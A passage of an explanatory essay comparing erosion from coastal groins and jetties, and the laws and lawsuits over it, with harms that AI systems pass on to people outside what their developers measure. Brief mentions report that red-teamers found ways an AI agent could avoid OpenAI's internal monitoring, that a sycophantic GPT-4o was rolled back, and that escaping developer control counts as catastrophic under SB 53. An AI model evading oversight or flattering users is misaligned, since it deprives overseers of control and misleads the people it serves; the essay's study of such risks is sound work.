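Publishing details before a project has released a fix could do more direct harm, since it tells attackers where to look. Anthropic keeps the details private until a disclosure window closes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic plans a 30-day window for high and critical severity flaws. A deadline encourages projects to act and lets users protect themselves, but projects with the longest queues will find it hardest to meet. There is little sign so far that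 attackers are exploiting these flaws. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two.

AI can also help with the repairs. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, reports that OSS Scanner sends a proposed fix with each report, which should save maintainers some work, especially when the fix is only a few lines long. They still have to decide whether to merge it, and METR's studies suggest that many fixes that pass the tests will need changes first. Once merged, the code needs upkeep for as long as the project uses it, much as sand has to be moved past a jetty for as long as the jetty stands.

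Companies that look for flaws in their own products seem to manage better. Anthropic wrote in May that a release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These companies both pay for the repairs and benefit from them, so they have a reason to match the number of searches to the number of engineers who can fix the flaws.

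An outside searcher can do something similar by checking its findings before sending them. Cornelißen's small AI-assisted search verifies every flaw and attaches a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The checking limits how many flaws the search can report, but it takes the searcher's time rather than the maintainers'.

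## Monitoring outside the protected area, on coasts and in AI

Curl's maintainers read the bug reports themselves, so they knew the reports were taking up their time. They could count them and change their rules. People outside a measured region often can't measure and respond to harm this way, because it is gradual or they don't know its source. Whoever caused the harm has little reason to look for it. North Carolina has tried to fix this for one kind of coastal structure by requiring the builder to monitor the shore on the other side of it.

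### What the groin law requires

In 2011, North Carolina's legislature made an exception to the state's ban on permanent structures, allowing terminal groins as a pilot programme. The current law, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Limitations on erosion control structures*, allows up to seven permits. Two communities have built a groin under the exception: Bald Head Island in 2015 and Ocean Isle Beach in 2022.

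An applicant has to fill the groin with sand during construction and design it to let some sand pass. At Westhampton Beach the Corps left its first compartments empty, and they took their sand from the natural flow. The applicant must also notify the property owners and local governments that the groin may affect. The application then needs a plan for managing the inlet and the shore around it, which must:

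- describe how the applicant will monitor the groin's effects after construction
- define a baseline for judging harm, and thresholds at which the applicant has to mitigate it
- set out what the mitigation will be
- provide for changing or removing the groin if mitigation can't fix the harm

The applicant must also show financial assurance, which means money or a guarantee that covers monitoring, mitigation and removal. This can be a bond, an insurance policy, an escrow account or a local government's power to tax, so a town may be able to satisfy the law by promising to raise the money later.

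The law doesn't specify distances or erosion rates. The applicant proposes the thresholds, and the Coastal Resources Commission, the state's coastal regulator, decides whether the plan is adequate. The commission must also find that the groin won't significantly harm private property or the public beach. It has to consider the groin's benefits when making that finding, so a gain behind the groin can offset a loss beyond it.

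### The changes of 2013

The 2011 law allowed a groin only where erosion imminently threatened buildings or infrastructure and other approaches were impractical, according to the N.C. Division of Coastal Management's *Report on the Implementation of Terminal Groin Legislation* (2024). In 2013 the legislature repealed the requirement to show that other approaches were impractical. It also stopped requiring the financial assurance to cover the restoration of property that the groin had damaged.

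Two other changes affect monitoring directly. By law, monitoring and mitigation requirements must now be reasonable and must not cost more than they are worth. But it is hard to know what a survey is worth before anyone has done it. Suppose surveying another mile of beach costs $40,000 a year and might reveal $1 million of damage that the town could then prevent. If the chance of finding such damage is 10%, the survey is worth $100,000 and passes the test. If the chance is 2%, it is worth $20,000 and fails. The estimate of that chance will usually come from the forecast in the application, so an optimistic forecast can justify less monitoring.

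The law also says that the plan need not address sea level rise. The N.C. Coastal Resources Commission Science Panel expects the sea off North Carolina to be a foot higher in 2050 than it was in 2000, which will increase erosion with or without groins. If the plan ignores this, the commission can't separate the groin's effect from the sea's. A town might be held responsible for shoreline retreat that would have happened anyway, or it might blame the rising sea for damage the groin caused. An applicant may include sea level rise in the plan, but the law gives the commission no power to require it.

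### Ocean Isle Beach before and after the groin

Ocean Isle Beach is a barrier island 5.6 miles (9 km) long that faces south. Its eastern end, beside Shallotte Inlet, has been eroding for decades, and some plots on the county's maps are now under water. By the time a federal appeals court reviewed the groin in 2021, the island had lost five houses and about 560 feet of street to the sea, and 45 more homes were at high risk.

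The groin extends 750 feet (230 metres) seaward from the shore and is anchored by another 300 feet on land. According to Coastal Review, it cost $11 million, and the town finished it in April 2022 alongside a project to add an estimated 700,000 cubic yards of sand to the beach. One owner of several properties had worried about the shore east of the groin, but said at the time that sand was building up there. The mayor couldn't think of any property owner who had spoken against the project.

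That same month, a developer registered the plan of a subdivision called the Pointe on the land east of the groin. *Variance Requests by lot owners in the Pointe at OIB subdivision* (Goebel, 2025), a memo by a lawyer for the state's environment department, describes what happened next. It includes facts that the state and the lot owners both accepted. Its several measures of the erosion differ enormously.

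| What surveyors or officials measured | Period | Landward retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Official long-term average, used for permits | Maps of 2020 | 5 feet a year |
| Proposed new average for the same area | Study of 2025 | 15.2–18.5 feet a year |
| Line between wet and dry sand, near the groin | May 2023 to May 2024 | 75–100 feet |
| Edge of the vegetation | October 2022 to July 2023 | About 150 feet |

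The vegetation line can retreat in a single bad season and take years to grow back, so its retreat of 150 feet in nine months is a poor guide to the long-term rate. The two averages come from different studies, and the gap between them doesn't measure the groin's effect. But all the recent figures are well above the rate the state was using.

### How the threshold worked

The town is responsible for monitoring its own groin and employs a consultant to do it. The first annual report, in 2023, found nothing that needed correcting. The state's coastal division passed this finding on to a legislative commission in January 2024, almost six months after the end of the period in which the vegetation retreated 150 feet.

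In May 2024, the shoreline crossed the threshold along a 73-foot section about 280 feet east of the groin, where it lay some 6 feet landward of the line. The monitoring report noted that the town had updated the threshold that year and recommended watching the area closely. The passage that Goebel quotes doesn't explain why the line had moved, or in which direction.

This is a success in one respect, because the town had to survey the shore on the far side of its groin, and the survey revealed a problem within about two years of construction. Nobody had to wait for a breach, as they did at Westhampton Beach. But by law a threshold marks the point at which harm "must be mitigated", and the response was more monitoring. Maintenance dredging at the inlet, due in the spring of 2025, was delayed until the following winter or spring.

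Changing a threshold during monitoring can be legitimate, because inlets move and engineers learn more about them. But if the threshold line moves landward along with the shore, the town can lose a lot of beach without the shore ever crossing the line. Impact penalties for AI systems have a similar weakness when they use a stepwise baseline, because they treat erosion from a groin that has already been built as normal. A simple safeguard would be to report the shore's distance from both the original line and the new one.

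### Whether the groin caused the erosion

The lot owners blamed the groin, pointing out that the erosion had accelerated after its completion and that their land was immediately downdrift. Conservation of mass partly supports their claim, since sand held on the groin's western side can't reach the eastern side.

The state's staff agreed that erosion was severe but thought it was "largely influenced by inlet processes". They noted that the site had eroded for decades and that erosion sped up after Hurricane Ian in 2022. Ian struck on 30 September, about two weeks before the first of the two dates used to measure the vegetation's retreat, so the storm itself can't account for all of that retreat. It may have left the beach low and exposed to ordinary winter waves.

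Figure Eight Island, whose owners had considered a terminal groin but had not built one, provides a rough comparison. Its northern end also lies beside an inlet, and during the 2025 storm season it eroded so badly that owners of 21 lots sought permission for oversized sandbag walls (Goebel, 2026, *Variance Requests by lot owners on Figure Eight Island*). Inlets can evidently cause this sort of damage without a groin. But this is only one other island, and it is weak evidence about the first two years at Ocean Isle Beach.

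The groin probably contributed to the erosion, but nobody knows how much. The monitoring can't determine this, because a threshold drawn on a map shows where the shoreline is, not where it would have been without the groin. This helps the neighbours, who don't have to prove the cause before the threshold applies, but it also lets the town argue for doing nothing on the grounds that the inlet moved the shoreline.

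A forecast could have served as the missing comparison. Before approving the groin, the Corps used a computer model called Delft3D to simulate its effects over five years. The model predicted that the eastern shore would lose sand for a year, stabilize and then start to grow, but in the second year the shore retreated by 75 to 100 feet.

The model's predictions had already looked too optimistic. For a future without the groin, it predicted a loss of 24,000 cubic yards of sand a year, while the historical rate was 91,000. The Corps used the historical rate to estimate the cost of adding sand but relied on the model for environmental effects, because it had no reliable records of past habitat to correct the model's estimates.

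The National Audubon Society, a conservation group, challenged this in court and lost. The judges reasoned that the Corps had used the same model for every option, so correcting the error would not have changed the ranking. That is a reasonable way to choose between options, because a model can rank them correctly even when its estimates of sand loss are wrong. But a harm threshold depends on how much sand the neighbours will actually lose, so setting one requires accurate estimates.

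### What the owners received

By August 2025 the eroding edge of the land was within 20 feet of the subdivision's road in places. The state allows sandbag walls up to 6 feet high and 20 feet wide to protect threatened roads and buildings, but not empty lots. In November the owners of eight empty lots asked for variances from these rules so they could build 708 feet of wall, 12 feet high and 40 feet wide, far enough seaward to protect the lots.

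State staff supported the larger size but opposed the placement. They argued that the bags already permitted would protect the road, and that a wall further seaward would leave the public little beach to walk on. According to the minutes (N.C. Coastal Resources Commission, 2025), the commission unanimously granted the owners all eight variances, on condition that the public could still walk along the seaward side.

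The Science Panel says that sandbags have the same adverse effects as other seawalls. In earlier work, it advised the state that limiting the size of sandbag walls mattered more than limiting how long they stayed. The sandbags gave the owners protection from erosion that the groin may have worsened, but they may now harm the public beach in front of the wall and the land beside it.

The owners had also raised the possibility of removing the groin or making it more porous. Its permit lets the state order either one if the harm outweighs the groin's "protective value". The law is much stricter for the builder, because it requires a plan to provide for removal when the harm can't be mitigated. Under the permit's test, a few lots would have to lose more than the rest of the eastern end gained. As long as the groin protects dozens of homes, even the complete loss of eight empty lots is unlikely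 to outweigh that benefit.

Some of these owners bought their lots in the summer of 2022, after the groin was complete, and could have known that the lots were on the downdrift side. That weakens their claim to sympathy but not the case for monitoring, since the same land would have eroded whoever owned it.

In April 2026 the commissioners visited the groin and the new sandbags. The meeting's minutes, N.C. Coastal Resources Commission (2026), record no decision about the groin, but the commission did begin the process of adopting new erosion rates. North Carolina typically requires new houses to stand at least 30 times the annual erosion rate behind the vegetation, which is 150 feet at 5 feet a year and 480 feet at 16 feet a year. If that rule applied at the Pointe, downdrift of the groin, owners could lose the right to build because of erosion that somebody else had increased. The higher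 rate would still be useful, because it would keep new houses out of danger.

### Buxton and Fort Fisher

Two older projects show how knowledge of downdrift harm depends on whether anyone studies that shore. At Buxton, near Cape Hatteras, the US Navy built three groins in 1969–70 to protect a naval station. The shore there had been retreating by more than 20 feet a year. The Science Panel thinks the groins slowed this for a time but also caused a shortage of sand to the south, where aerial photographs show the shoreline set back. Researchers have studied the southern shore less closely than the beach among the groins, so the panel could describe the harm but not say how large it was.

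The groins have since decayed, and Dare County is rebuilding the southernmost one. In February 2026 the state decided that this was a repair and didn't need a coastal permit, according to DredgeWire's *Dare County NC issues permit for Buxton beach nourishment* (2026). A permit would have been the natural way to require a survey of the shore to the south. The Science Panel's final report, released six months later, recommends that when work restores a decayed structure's ability to trap sand, the state review that work as if the structure were new.

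The Outer Banks Voice's *Latest update on Buxton beach nourishment and groin repair* (2026) shows that the work was under way in September. Surveys from before and after the repair could show how a working groin affects neighbouring beaches, but the county is adding about 2 million cubic yards of sand at the same time. That could hide the groin's effect for years, so the surveys would have to continue until after the sand has washed away.

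At Fort Fisher, the state knew which shore was at risk before it agreed to the revetment. The Corps had predicted an extra 1.6 feet of erosion a year, and the state promised to mitigate it if necessary. It has never had to, because sand was added at Kure Beach. This is the best outcome of any coastal case here, but the sand came from a project with a different purpose, and the predicted erosion could still happen if the deliveries stopped. An extra 1.6 feet would also be hard to detect on a shore that was already losing more than 10 feet a year, so the state would have to keep surveying for a long time.

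### The debate over allowing more

*'You're picking who gets protected'* (Wagner, 2026) reported in June that the state Senate was considering a rollback of the ban while the panel urged caution. The next test of the existing law is North Topsail Beach, which wants a terminal groin at New River Inlet. The groin would be 2,021 feet long, almost twice the full length of the one at Ocean Isle Beach. The public could comment on the draft environmental study until 19 October (Coastal Review, 2026, *Public review opens for N. Topsail Beach terminal groin plan*). People whose homes were at risk supported the groin at the September hearing, and the plan also includes shifting the inlet's channel and adding sand over the long term (Talton, 2026, *Residents voice support for North Topsail Beach's sand plan*).

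People who need protection have a clear reason to attend such a hearing, but those who might lose sand in five years may not know it yet. The legal requirement to notify them helps only if the applicant has correctly predicted who they are.

If the state allows more structures, the Science Panel wants each permit to require a funded plan for monitoring the downdrift and neighbouring shores. The plan would specify in advance which results lead to mitigation, changes or removal. The groin law already requires most of this. The panel's more useful additions are independent scientists to review each project and money for the state to hire its own coastal engineers. At Ocean Isle Beach, the law had a threshold, but the town itself drew the line and measured the distance to it.

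### Three state laws on AI

American states have begun to require some monitoring of AI developers too. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

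New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes New York's rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes those in Illinois.

| Law | Takes effect | Main threshold | Reports and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Incidents within 15 days |
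| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Over $500 million in revenue | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

SB 53 sets a far higher threshold for harm than the one used on the coast. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as the model helping somebody make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. At Ocean Isle Beach, the threshold was a line marked on the beach, and the shoreline moved 6 feet past it.

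None of the AI cases examined here would count under SB 53. Traffic on residential streets, a friend who never gets an apology and a maintainer's lost evenings are all small harms that add up over many separate events. SB 53 is meant to prevent disasters, so leaving these harms out isn't a defect in the law. But a company could comply with it in full and collect no information about ordinary displaced harm.

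The threshold for which models count has also become less reliable. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) says that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Such models would fall below California's threshold, even though they are more capable than the models legislators had in mind. The legislature chose computing power because it is easy to measure, but better training methods have since made it a worse proxy for what a model can do.

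### Whether AI has equivalents of the coastal requirements

| Coastal requirement | Nearest equivalent in AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | Published safety frameworks | They concentrate on severe risks |
| Baseline | Occasional experiments by companies | SB 53 doesn't require one |
| Harm threshold | SB 53's definitions; limits that developers set themselves | Small, repeated harms don't count |
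| Mitigation | Measures in the developer's framework | No duty to repair outsiders' losses |
| Removal | Withdrawing a model or restoring an older version | Impossible once anyone can download the model |
| Financial assurance | None in SB 53 | Nobody sets money aside in advance |
| Notice to neighbours | None; Californians can report incidents themselves | People may not know that an AI system affected them |

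Removal is the one requirement that can be easier to meet in AI than on coasts. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within days of releasing the sycophantic one, while dismantling a groin means digging up thousands of tonnes of rock. Removal is this easy only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people can keep using their copies indefinitely.

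AI developers monitor their systems after release, but mostly through their own records and users. A record of a user's conversation about a quarrel with a friend doesn't show what later happened to the friend. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, goes a little further. It suggests ways to monitor a model after release, including regular discussions with the people the model affects.

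Two cases described earlier come closer to surveying the downdrift beach. In its routing experiment, Google measured speeds on the roads that took the diverted cars as well as the roads it was trying to relieve. In its public count of software flaws, Anthropic tracks each report after sending it and shows whether the maintainers have fixed the flaw. But both companies chose what to measure. Google reported nothing about noise on residential streets, and Anthropic's count doesn't include the hours maintainers spend on false alarms.

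Independent audits could help detect displaced harm, depending on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only whether a company has followed its own framework will find such harm only if the framework covers it. Ocean Isle Beach had a similar problem, because even an honest surveyor would have measured against the town's line.

Outside researchers can ask questions that the company didn't. Milli and colleagues recruited Twitter users without the company's help and measured how its algorithm affected their opinions of political opponents. That approach is slow and captures only what users can see. Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms.

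This kind of access can also show where a company's own monitoring stops. In 2026 two researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

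### Finding the downdrift side of an AI system

A coastal engineer knows roughly where to look for damage, because waves carry sand along the shore in a known direction. People monitoring an AI system have no comparable way to narrow the search. Its effects can reach people anywhere, and two neighbours may have entirely different experiences of the same system.

To find an AI system's downdrift area, we can ask what the system stopped doing, or began producing more of, to raise its score, and who has to deal with the result. A navigation app sends cars onto other streets, and those streets are its downdrift area. A coding agent leaves unfinished work for maintainers. For a chatbot trained for approval, the people to study are those its users talk about. The downdrift area of an AI system is a group of people connected by what the system passes on to them, and they may live thousands of miles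 apart.

Once somebody has identified the group, they need a baseline. A company can create one by releasing a system in some places before others. Suppose the water company from earlier introduces its telephone system in ten towns and waits six months before introducing it in ten similar ones. The advice offices in all twenty count visits about water bills. In the first ten towns, the average office goes from 100 visits a month to 140. In the other ten it goes from 100 to 115, because the company has also raised its prices. The estimated effect of the telephone system is

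(140 − 100) − (115 − 100) = 25 extra visits a month at each office

Without the second group of towns, the company's critics would blame the system for all 40 extra visits. The method assumes that visits in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system, and that customers in one group don't take their problems to offices in the other.

This can't find a harm in a group that nobody thought to study. A channel for public complaints may catch some of these cases, and SB 53 provides one for critical safety incidents. A similar channel for smaller harms would attract many unfounded complaints that someone would also have to read.

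Harm that spreads thinly is the hardest to detect. In the first coastal example, a retreat of 0.9 metres a year would take about 17 years to exceed the beach's seasonal movement of 15 metres. Surveyors can detect it much sooner by measuring at the same time each year and averaging over many points. Similarly, a system that takes one minute a week from each of a million people may have no noticeable effect on any of them, but the total is almost 17,000 hours a week. Only a large comparison could detect that loss, and perhaps only the company that runs the system could arrange one.

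The company and the people affected also have opposite reasons to misjudge the result. An advice office that wants more funding might overcount visits, while the water company would prefer a low figure. Before the launch, they could agree on what counts as a visit, who will do the counting and how many extra visits would oblige the company to change the system. If they later changed that threshold, they would also have to publish the result under the old one.

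## Who pays for displaced harm, on coasts and in AI

Even if everyone agrees on how to count displaced harm, they still have to decide who pays for it. On American coasts, people who lost land because of a neighbouring structure have sued, and Congress has given the Army Corps of Engineers power to repair damage from its own harbours. These lawsuits and repairs have provided some sand and money, usually decades late. Courts and legislatures now face similar questions about AI.

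### The jetties at Montauk

Two rock jetties hold open the entrance to Lake Montauk Harbor, New York's largest commercial fishing port, near the eastern tip of Long Island. Sand drifts from east to west here, and the beach west of the jetties has eroded.

Property owners on that beach sued in 2011. In June 2018 a jury found the Town of East Hampton liable for private nuisance (unreasonable interference with the use of someone's land) and for trespass, because water had come onto the owners' land. It awarded them $355,961. According to The East Hampton Star's *Town Not Liable for Erosion West of Montauk Jetties* (2019), the money was for seven of the 11 plaintiffs, which averages about $51,000 each. Judge Joanna Seybert set the verdict aside in March 2019, and a federal appeals court upheld her decision in September 2021.

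The outcome depended on who controlled the jetties and when that control began. The appeal opinion in *Cangemi v. United States*, published on FindLaw, gives the history. A private developer built the jetties in 1926, and the company failed in the Depression. The town took ownership in 1941 and a year later granted the federal government a permanent right to use and develop the harbour. The Corps extended the jetties to their present length in 1968 and still maintains them. The town still owns them, but federal law forbids it to interfere with them.

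In New York, the duty to stop a nuisance comes from the power to control the property. Owners who have given up control are liable only for a nuisance they created or had reason to know about when they handed over the property. The town had not built the jetties, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that it expected erosion in 1942. The town knew about the erosion by 1994, when it wrote to the Corps about "severe downdrift scouring", but the judges held that this knowledge came half a century too late to create a duty.

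The owners reasonably replied that they were asking the town only to move sand past the jetties, not to remove them. The town had planned to truck 5,000 to 10,000 cubic yards of sand from its own beach on the eastern side and had obtained permits, but it never started. The judges answered that the town had no obligation to do this, even if it was best placed to. A contrary ruling would have made the town pay for federal structures it couldn't change. But under this ruling, the town kept the benefits of the harbour and a wider public beach and owed nothing to the people on the other side.

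### Why the federal builder escaped

The Corps did control the jetties, and the owners also sued the United States. People can sue the federal government for damages only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims but makes an exception for "discretionary functions". The exception covers decisions of a kind that involves weighing public policy, if no rule dictated what officials had to do. It applies even if officials abused their discretion.

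The owners argued that the Corps had broken a binding rule. In 2002 the Corps had signed an agreement to complete a study of the harbour "expeditiously", and a later Corps policy limited some studies to three years. The judges held that "expeditiously" set no deadline and that the policy exempted this study because the Corps had held a planning meeting for it in 2006. The final report came in February 2021, 19 years after the agreement. The judges called the delays significant and largely unexplained but did not find them unlawful.

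During the study, the Corps had presented a $26 million plan to improve navigation, a $41 million plan that also included regular sand bypassing (starting with about 230,000 cubic yards), and the option of doing nothing. Choosing among these was a policy decision, so the exception protected the Corps from liability even though it had control. The town had escaped liability because it lacked control.

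Neither decision found that the jetties were harmless. The owners might still have struggled to prove how much of the erosion the jetties caused. The town's lawyers argued that the owners' expert could not separate the jetties' effect from other causes and had left out sea level rise, according to *Cangemi v. Town of East Hampton* in the Climate Litigation Database.

### Gradual harm and promised repairs at Port Canaveral

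Owners can avoid the exception by suing under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the federal government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Erosion from a federal project can count as a taking, and owners don't have to prove carelessness. But they must sue within six years of the date their claim arose, and they can recover only for land above the high-water mark. The Montauk owners included such a claim and lost it because they sued too late.

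It is hard to say when a claim about erosion arises. At Port Canaveral, on Florida's east coast, the Corps cut a harbour through a barrier island in the 1950s and built a jetty on each side of the entrance. The harbour interrupted the flow of sand to 41 miles of beach further south. When 271 landowners sued in December 1992, the trial court dismissed their claim as decades late.

The Federal Circuit revived it in *Applegate v. United States* (1994), relying on a 1947 Supreme Court case about land that a dam had flooded from time to time. When the government takes property through a gradual physical process, the owner may wait to sue until the situation has stabilized enough to reveal the extent of the loss. Otherwise owners would have to sue at the first sign of damage and guess at future losses, or bring a new claim for each strip of land that washed away.

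The government had also kept promising a repair. Congress authorized money for a sand transfer plant in 1962. The Corps postponed the plant in 1971 for more research, postponed it again when a submarine base produced spare sand, and proposed it once more in 1988, but still had not built it when the judges ruled. Meanwhile, its dredgers had carried most of the sand from the channel out to sea and dumped it miles offshore. The judges reasoned that owners could not tell whether their losses were permanent while the government was still planning to reverse them, so the six-year limit for suing had not started to run by 1986.

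Florida Trend's *Sand Settlement* reports that a 1999 settlement led to a $42 million project that rebuilt 12.7 miles of beach. After further appeals, the government also paid 317 owners $3.1 million, an average of just under $10,000 each. Most of the value came as sand, as it did in the Westhampton settlement. A smaller suit over dredging near Dauphin Island, Alabama, also ended with $1.5 million to restore beaches, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Settlement Reached In Dauphin Island Erosion Suit* (2009).

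The payments in Florida depended partly on how long each person had owned the land. The Court of Federal Claims noted that all but one of the plaintiffs had acquired their property after construction of the harbour began. Somebody who buys an eroding lot at a discount has lost less than the person who sold it, but the seller usually isn't part of the lawsuit.

### How Banks came down to $1,956

St. Joseph Harbor, on the Michigan shore of Lake Michigan, has had jetties since the 1830s. Between 1950 and 1989 the Army Corps of Engineers encased them in steel sheets, which stopped sand passing through. Owners of 37 properties along 4.5 miles of shore to the south began suing in 1999.

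The plaintiffs spent 15 years establishing that they had sued in time. The trial court twice ruled that they had sued too late, and the appeals court reversed it in 2003 and 2014. The Corps had been adding sand since the 1970s but did not describe the damage as permanent until its reports of 1996 to 1999. In a petition, the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the government's repair efforts should extend the time for suing. The government's objection has some merit, because an agency has a reason not to attempt repairs if they prolong its legal exposure. But under the opposite rule, an agency could escape any claim by promising sand for six years.

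The next dispute was over how much of the erosion the jetties had caused. The trial court adopted a figure of 30%, based on a 1973 Corps study which found that the jetties blocked 110,000 of the 316,000 cubic yards of sand moving south each year, though that fraction is nearer 35%. But when the same court considered whether the Corps had replaced enough sand, it used an estimate of only 50,000 cubic yards blocked. If the Corps replaces 50,000 cubic yards a year, the shore is 60,000 short every year by the first estimate, while by the second the deliveries seem to repair everything.

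The type of lakebed mattered too, because people can replace sand but not clay. When the sand covering a clay bed gets thin, waves drag it across the clay and wear the clay down. Before the lawsuit, the Corps had consistently classified this shore as having a clay bed, but during the lawsuit its expert said that nearly all of the owners' land was on a sandy bed. The trial court believed the expert and concluded that the Corps had made up for all the erosion it had caused since 1970. In May 2016 the court awarded a total of $1,956.27, plus interest, for walls and other protection that owners had paid for before then.

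The owners had claimed $19.1 million for land lost to erosion. The gap arose partly because the government's appraiser priced each lot by the width of its lake frontage, so a lot could lose half its depth and keep its full value. Even so, the appraiser found losses of $465,000 on five of the lots, but the trial court awarded nothing for them.

In *Banks v. US* (2017), the Federal Circuit threw out the award. The judges gave more weight to what the Corps had written before the lawsuit than to what its expert said during it. They found that some of the damage was irreversible and told the trial court to value the lost land and likely future losses. They refused to award anything for the missing sand itself, which the owners had priced at about $1.4 million a year. The case went back to the trial court for a third time, eighteen years after the first claims.

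Claims for taken land can be easier to win when the harm is sudden and planned. The Corps operates two dams that protect central Houston, and it planned to use all of their storage even if the water flooded private land upstream. That land flooded during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The Federal Circuit's *Ablan v. US* (2025) upheld the government's liability, but the amount remains to be settled, and in July 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) was still considering an appeal to the Supreme Court. The flood came on known dates, from reservoirs under one agency's control, and the plan had anticipated it. The owners at St. Joseph, by contrast, lost land slowly and from several causes, while an agency partly repaired the damage.

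### Section 111 and the wait at Oceanside

Section 111 of the River and Harbor Act of 1968 authorizes the Corps to study, prevent and mitigate shore damage caused by federal navigation works, even if no one sues. Owners don't have to overcome the government's immunity, and the Corps can place sand along a whole beach, which also helps people whose losses are too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

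Section 111 allows the Corps to make repairs but does not require it to. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* shows that the federal government originally paid the entire cost, including upkeep. Since 1986 it has shared the cost with a state or local body, in the same proportions as for the harbour that did the damage. That body must also agree to operate and maintain the repair, according to the U.S. Code's *Shore damage prevention or mitigation*. People downdrift may therefore pay, through their taxes, part of the cost of repairing their own beach.

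If the federal share of the initial cost exceeds $15 million ($12.5 million until January 2025), Congress has to approve the project specifically. The latest round of sand at Westhampton Beach cost $41.2 million, so a serious repair can easily need that approval.

Oceanside, in southern California, has waited decades for repairs. During the Second World War the military built a harbour for Camp Pendleton, a Marine base just north of the city. The federal government first acknowledged responsibility for the resulting erosion in 1953, according to Rep. Mike Levin's office (2026). Congress authorized a repair study in 2000, and work began afterwards. The study was expected to take three years, according to an earlier statement from Levin's office (2022), but the Army Corps of Engineers had abandoned it by 2019. Levin, who represents the area, then secured a legal requirement to finish the study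 and more than $4 million to fund it.

The Corps released a draft plan in June 2026, 73 years after the acknowledgement. According to the City of Oceanside, the plan calls for about 4 million cubic yards of sand, a beach 85 feet wide and replenishment every ten years for 40 years. Congress still has to authorize and fund it. The plan leaves the harbour as it is because the Corps ruled out changes to the harbour's structures early on, along with seawalls and offshore reefs (*Corps hosts public meeting for shoreline mitigation study*, from DVIDS, lists the options).

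Admitting fault helped in one way, since the federal government paid for the whole study. But Timberlake, a city official, told Voice of San Diego that nearby cities that agreed to pay 35% of the cost of their own projects got sand sooner. The admission also did not settle how much sand the government owes. North Coast Current's *Comment window open on Oceanside sand plan* (2026) reports federal estimates that the harbour contributed to the loss of 1.4 to 1.6 million cubic yards. A notice in the Federal Register (2016) also lists dams, storms and river sand mining as causes.

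### What builders save by not paying

People who build protective structures can usually ignore the harm to their neighbours, who rarely collect compensation. *Estimating Option Values and Spillover Damages for Coastal Protection* (Dundas and Lewis, 2020) uses property sales in Oregon to derive the figures given earlier, a gain of 13–22% for protected land and a loss of 8% for unprotected neighbours. Oregon generally allows walls and revetments only on land developed by 1977, so the researchers could compare similar properties under different rules.

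If three lots in a row are each worth $500,000 and the middle owner builds a wall, that owner gains $65,000 to $110,000 and the two neighbours lose $40,000 each. Before counting the cost of the wall, the three owners together end up somewhere between $15,000 worse off and $30,000 better off. If the owner had to compensate the neighbours, building would make financial sense only when the gain exceeded their losses, but without that obligation the owner builds either way.

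These estimates reflect what buyers are willing to pay, so they include expected erosion as well as damage that has already happened. They don't include the public beach, which nobody buys or sells. The example also suggests why neighbours seldom sue, since a case like *Banks* would cost many times the $40,000 loss in lawyers' and experts' fees.

### Negligence and strict liability for AI

Liability could give AI developers a similar reason to consider people outside the measured region. Under negligence, someone who causes harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. American lawyers often express this with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A person is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Under strict liability, they pay even if they took every reasonable precaution.

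In the example from the previous section, the water company's telephone system caused 25 extra visits a month at each of ten advice offices. If each visit costs an office $30, the harm is $90,000 a year. Suppose the company could prevent $60,000 of that harm by spending $50,000 a year to let difficult callers reach a person. Failing to do so would be negligent. If the company did so, the offices would still bear the remaining $30,000 under negligence, but the company would pay it under strict liability. Strict liability therefore also makes the company consider whether the system is worth running.

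In practice, courts would probably award the advice offices nothing under either rule. American law generally recognizes no duty to avoid causing strangers purely financial losses, and a maintainer's lost evening or a resident's slower drive doesn't count as an injury to a person or property. The beach owners at least lost land, but the law doesn't compensate much of the displaced harm in the AI cases, even when someone clearly proves it.

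### The European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) is due to apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, explicitly including software and AI systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Anyone injured can claim compensation, including people who never used the product.

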